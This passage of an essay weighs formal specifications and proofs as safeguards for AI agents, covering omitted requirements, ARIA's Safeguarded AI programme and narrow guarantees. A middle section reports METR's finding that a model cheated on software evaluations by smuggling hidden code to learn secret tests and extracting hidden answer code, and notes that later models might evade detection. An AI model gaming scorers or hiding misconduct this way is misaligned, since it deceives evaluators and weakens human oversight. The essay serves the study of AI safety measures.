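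Even a real guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can look for signs that they no longer hold. The critic from the workshop welcomed monitoring but overlooked this use when calling it "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. The critic's objection to the word "guaranteed" is stronger, because the word is likely to make buyers forget that the guarantee is conditional.

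### Requirements that nobody wrote down

CompCert's developers could compare their definitions with a processor manual, but no manual states everything a customer wants from a delivery robot. The customer would object if the robot blocked the stairs, woke the baby or left a birthday present where the children could see it, but might not mention any of this beforehand. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people disagree even about what counts as "harm" in borderline cases.

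Human programmers often fill gaps in a specification from their own knowledge, as IronFleet's did when they filtered duplicate requests that the specification ignored. As a hypothetical example, suppose people want 100 things from a system, the specification omits 10 of them, and the programmers overlook 20. The proof catches any mistake about the 90 requirements in the specification. If the omissions and oversights are independent, the programmers overlook a fifth of the 10 omitted requirements, so the proof fails to catch about 2 of their oversights.

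An optimiser that searches for any behaviour satisfying the formula also meets the 90 listed requirements. For the 10 unlisted ones, it has no information about what people want beyond the formula. If it violates half of those, the system fails on 5 requirements.

The comparison depends heavily on independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption for software in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

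Specifiers and programmers may do so too. Suppose 8 of the programmers' 20 mistakes fall among the 10 omitted requirements:

| Source of the behaviour | Share of the 10 omitted requirements violated | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, independent mistakes | 20% | 2 |
| Optimiser | 50% | 5 |
| Programmers, closely related mistakes | 80% | 8 |

In the last case, which resembles the leftpad proofs, the programmers do worse than the optimiser.

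The optimiser's 50 per cent isn't fixed either. If respecting a requirement doesn't slow the robot down or make success less likely, the robot may respect it by accident. If ignoring the requirement helps, as when a shortcut runs through a flower bed, a strong optimiser will tend to ignore it every time. The share of violations could therefore rise as optimisers improve, even though the formula stays the same.

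Some AI systems have information beyond the formula. For example, a robot that uses a language model may have learned from human writing that people dislike trampled flowers. This knowledge could reduce the number of violations, provided that later training on the formula doesn't teach the robot to disregard it. A controller trained only on the formula has no such knowledge.

Designers could also deliberately add a second source by having two teams write specifications. If each omits 10 requirements independently, they omit only 1 in common. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could find cases in which two candidate specifications differ, so that people can decide between them. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason for caution here too. Two specifications from the same language model, or from two engineers with the same training, will probably share more than 1 omission, and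 comparing them can't reveal the shared ones.

### Agents that exploit their scorers

Direct evidence shows that capable AI systems use gaps between a measure of success and the intended task, but this evidence concerns test scorers, not logical formulas. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

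METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its score. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate solutions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

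The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the detected rate is not a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

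A test scorer and a labelling function both decide whether a task counts as done. The evaluation shows that a model may look for ways to get a favourable decision without doing the task, but not how often a robot would do this with a temporal-logic objective. Nobody had given GPT-5.6 Sol such a formula, and a scorer that runs a limited set of tests is easier to satisfy without doing the task than a proof about every input.

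METR recognised the cheating because its staff knew what the tasks were for and could compare the model's behaviour with that purpose, a second source of intent that the scorer lacked. This check works only while people can detect the behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was fairly overt, but warned that if later models appeared to misbehave much less, they might have learned to avoid detection.

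### A change of plan in Britain

The largest practical attempt the defenders describe is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led at first. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work behind a "gatekeeper", which would allow an action only after verifying it. Those running it hoped that success would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

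In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved £18 million to the mathematical tools. Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

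In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. The first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

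Dalrymple also expects the tools to help train AI. He says a proof kernel is much harder to "reward hack" than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This improves on the kind of scorer that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited. But a kernel checks only the statement it receives, and AI provers have already earned credit for proving mistranslated theorems.

Ammann recognises this, writing that as AI produces more of the proofs, the trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore paying for tools that help people state what they want, show them surprising consequences of a specification, and look for hidden assumptions. Researchers in another strand study how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. These are plans, and the programme runs until the end of 2027, so it's too early to tell whether the tools will help people find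 errors that reviewers of today's formulas miss. The plan also raises an older difficulty, because anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system in front of them.

### Where designers of agents have an advantage

A specification for an agent can be much shorter than one for a whole compiler or kernel if it covers only what the agent must never do. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with such cases, for example a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. This rule needs longer definitions of "log in" and "valid", and a login with a stolen password would still satisfy it. But security engineers have argued about these terms for decades, so anyone writing a new specification would start with a good list of known mistakes.

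Designers can also reuse a short specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the first few systems to require the work of writing good specifications and building verifiers, after which checking another AI system would take much less. As with Arm's processor specification, reuse means more people may notice an error, but it also spreads any error they miss to more systems.

An optimiser can help designers find errors before deployment if they train a robot on the formula in simulation and watch what it does. The robot that never lets go of the parcel would probably appear early, because holding on is an easy way to satisfy the formula. This is a form of negative testing in which nobody has to invent the faulty behaviour. Human programmers rarely explore a specification as thoroughly as an optimiser does, since they already have a sensible program in mind. However, the simulation has the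 same mistakes as the world model, so it won't contain a glass panel or a running child unless somebody has put one there.

Ammann proposes a stricter defence for problems with a definite answer. The verifier would require a proof that the AI system's answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system could only give that answer or decline, which would leave it almost no way to include a hidden message or a harmful choice. This removes the freedom that a loose specification gives an optimiser, but it doesn't correct a wrong specification. The leftpad specification was wrong even though it allowed exactly one output for each input.

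Narrow guarantees remain useful even when the rest of an objective is wrong. The proof of "G ¬hit", one half of the delivery robot's formula, depends on assumptions about the sensors that detect people, the brakes and walking speeds, but not on the meaning of "delivered". If those assumptions hold, the robot will still stop for people even if it leaves every parcel beside the glass panel.
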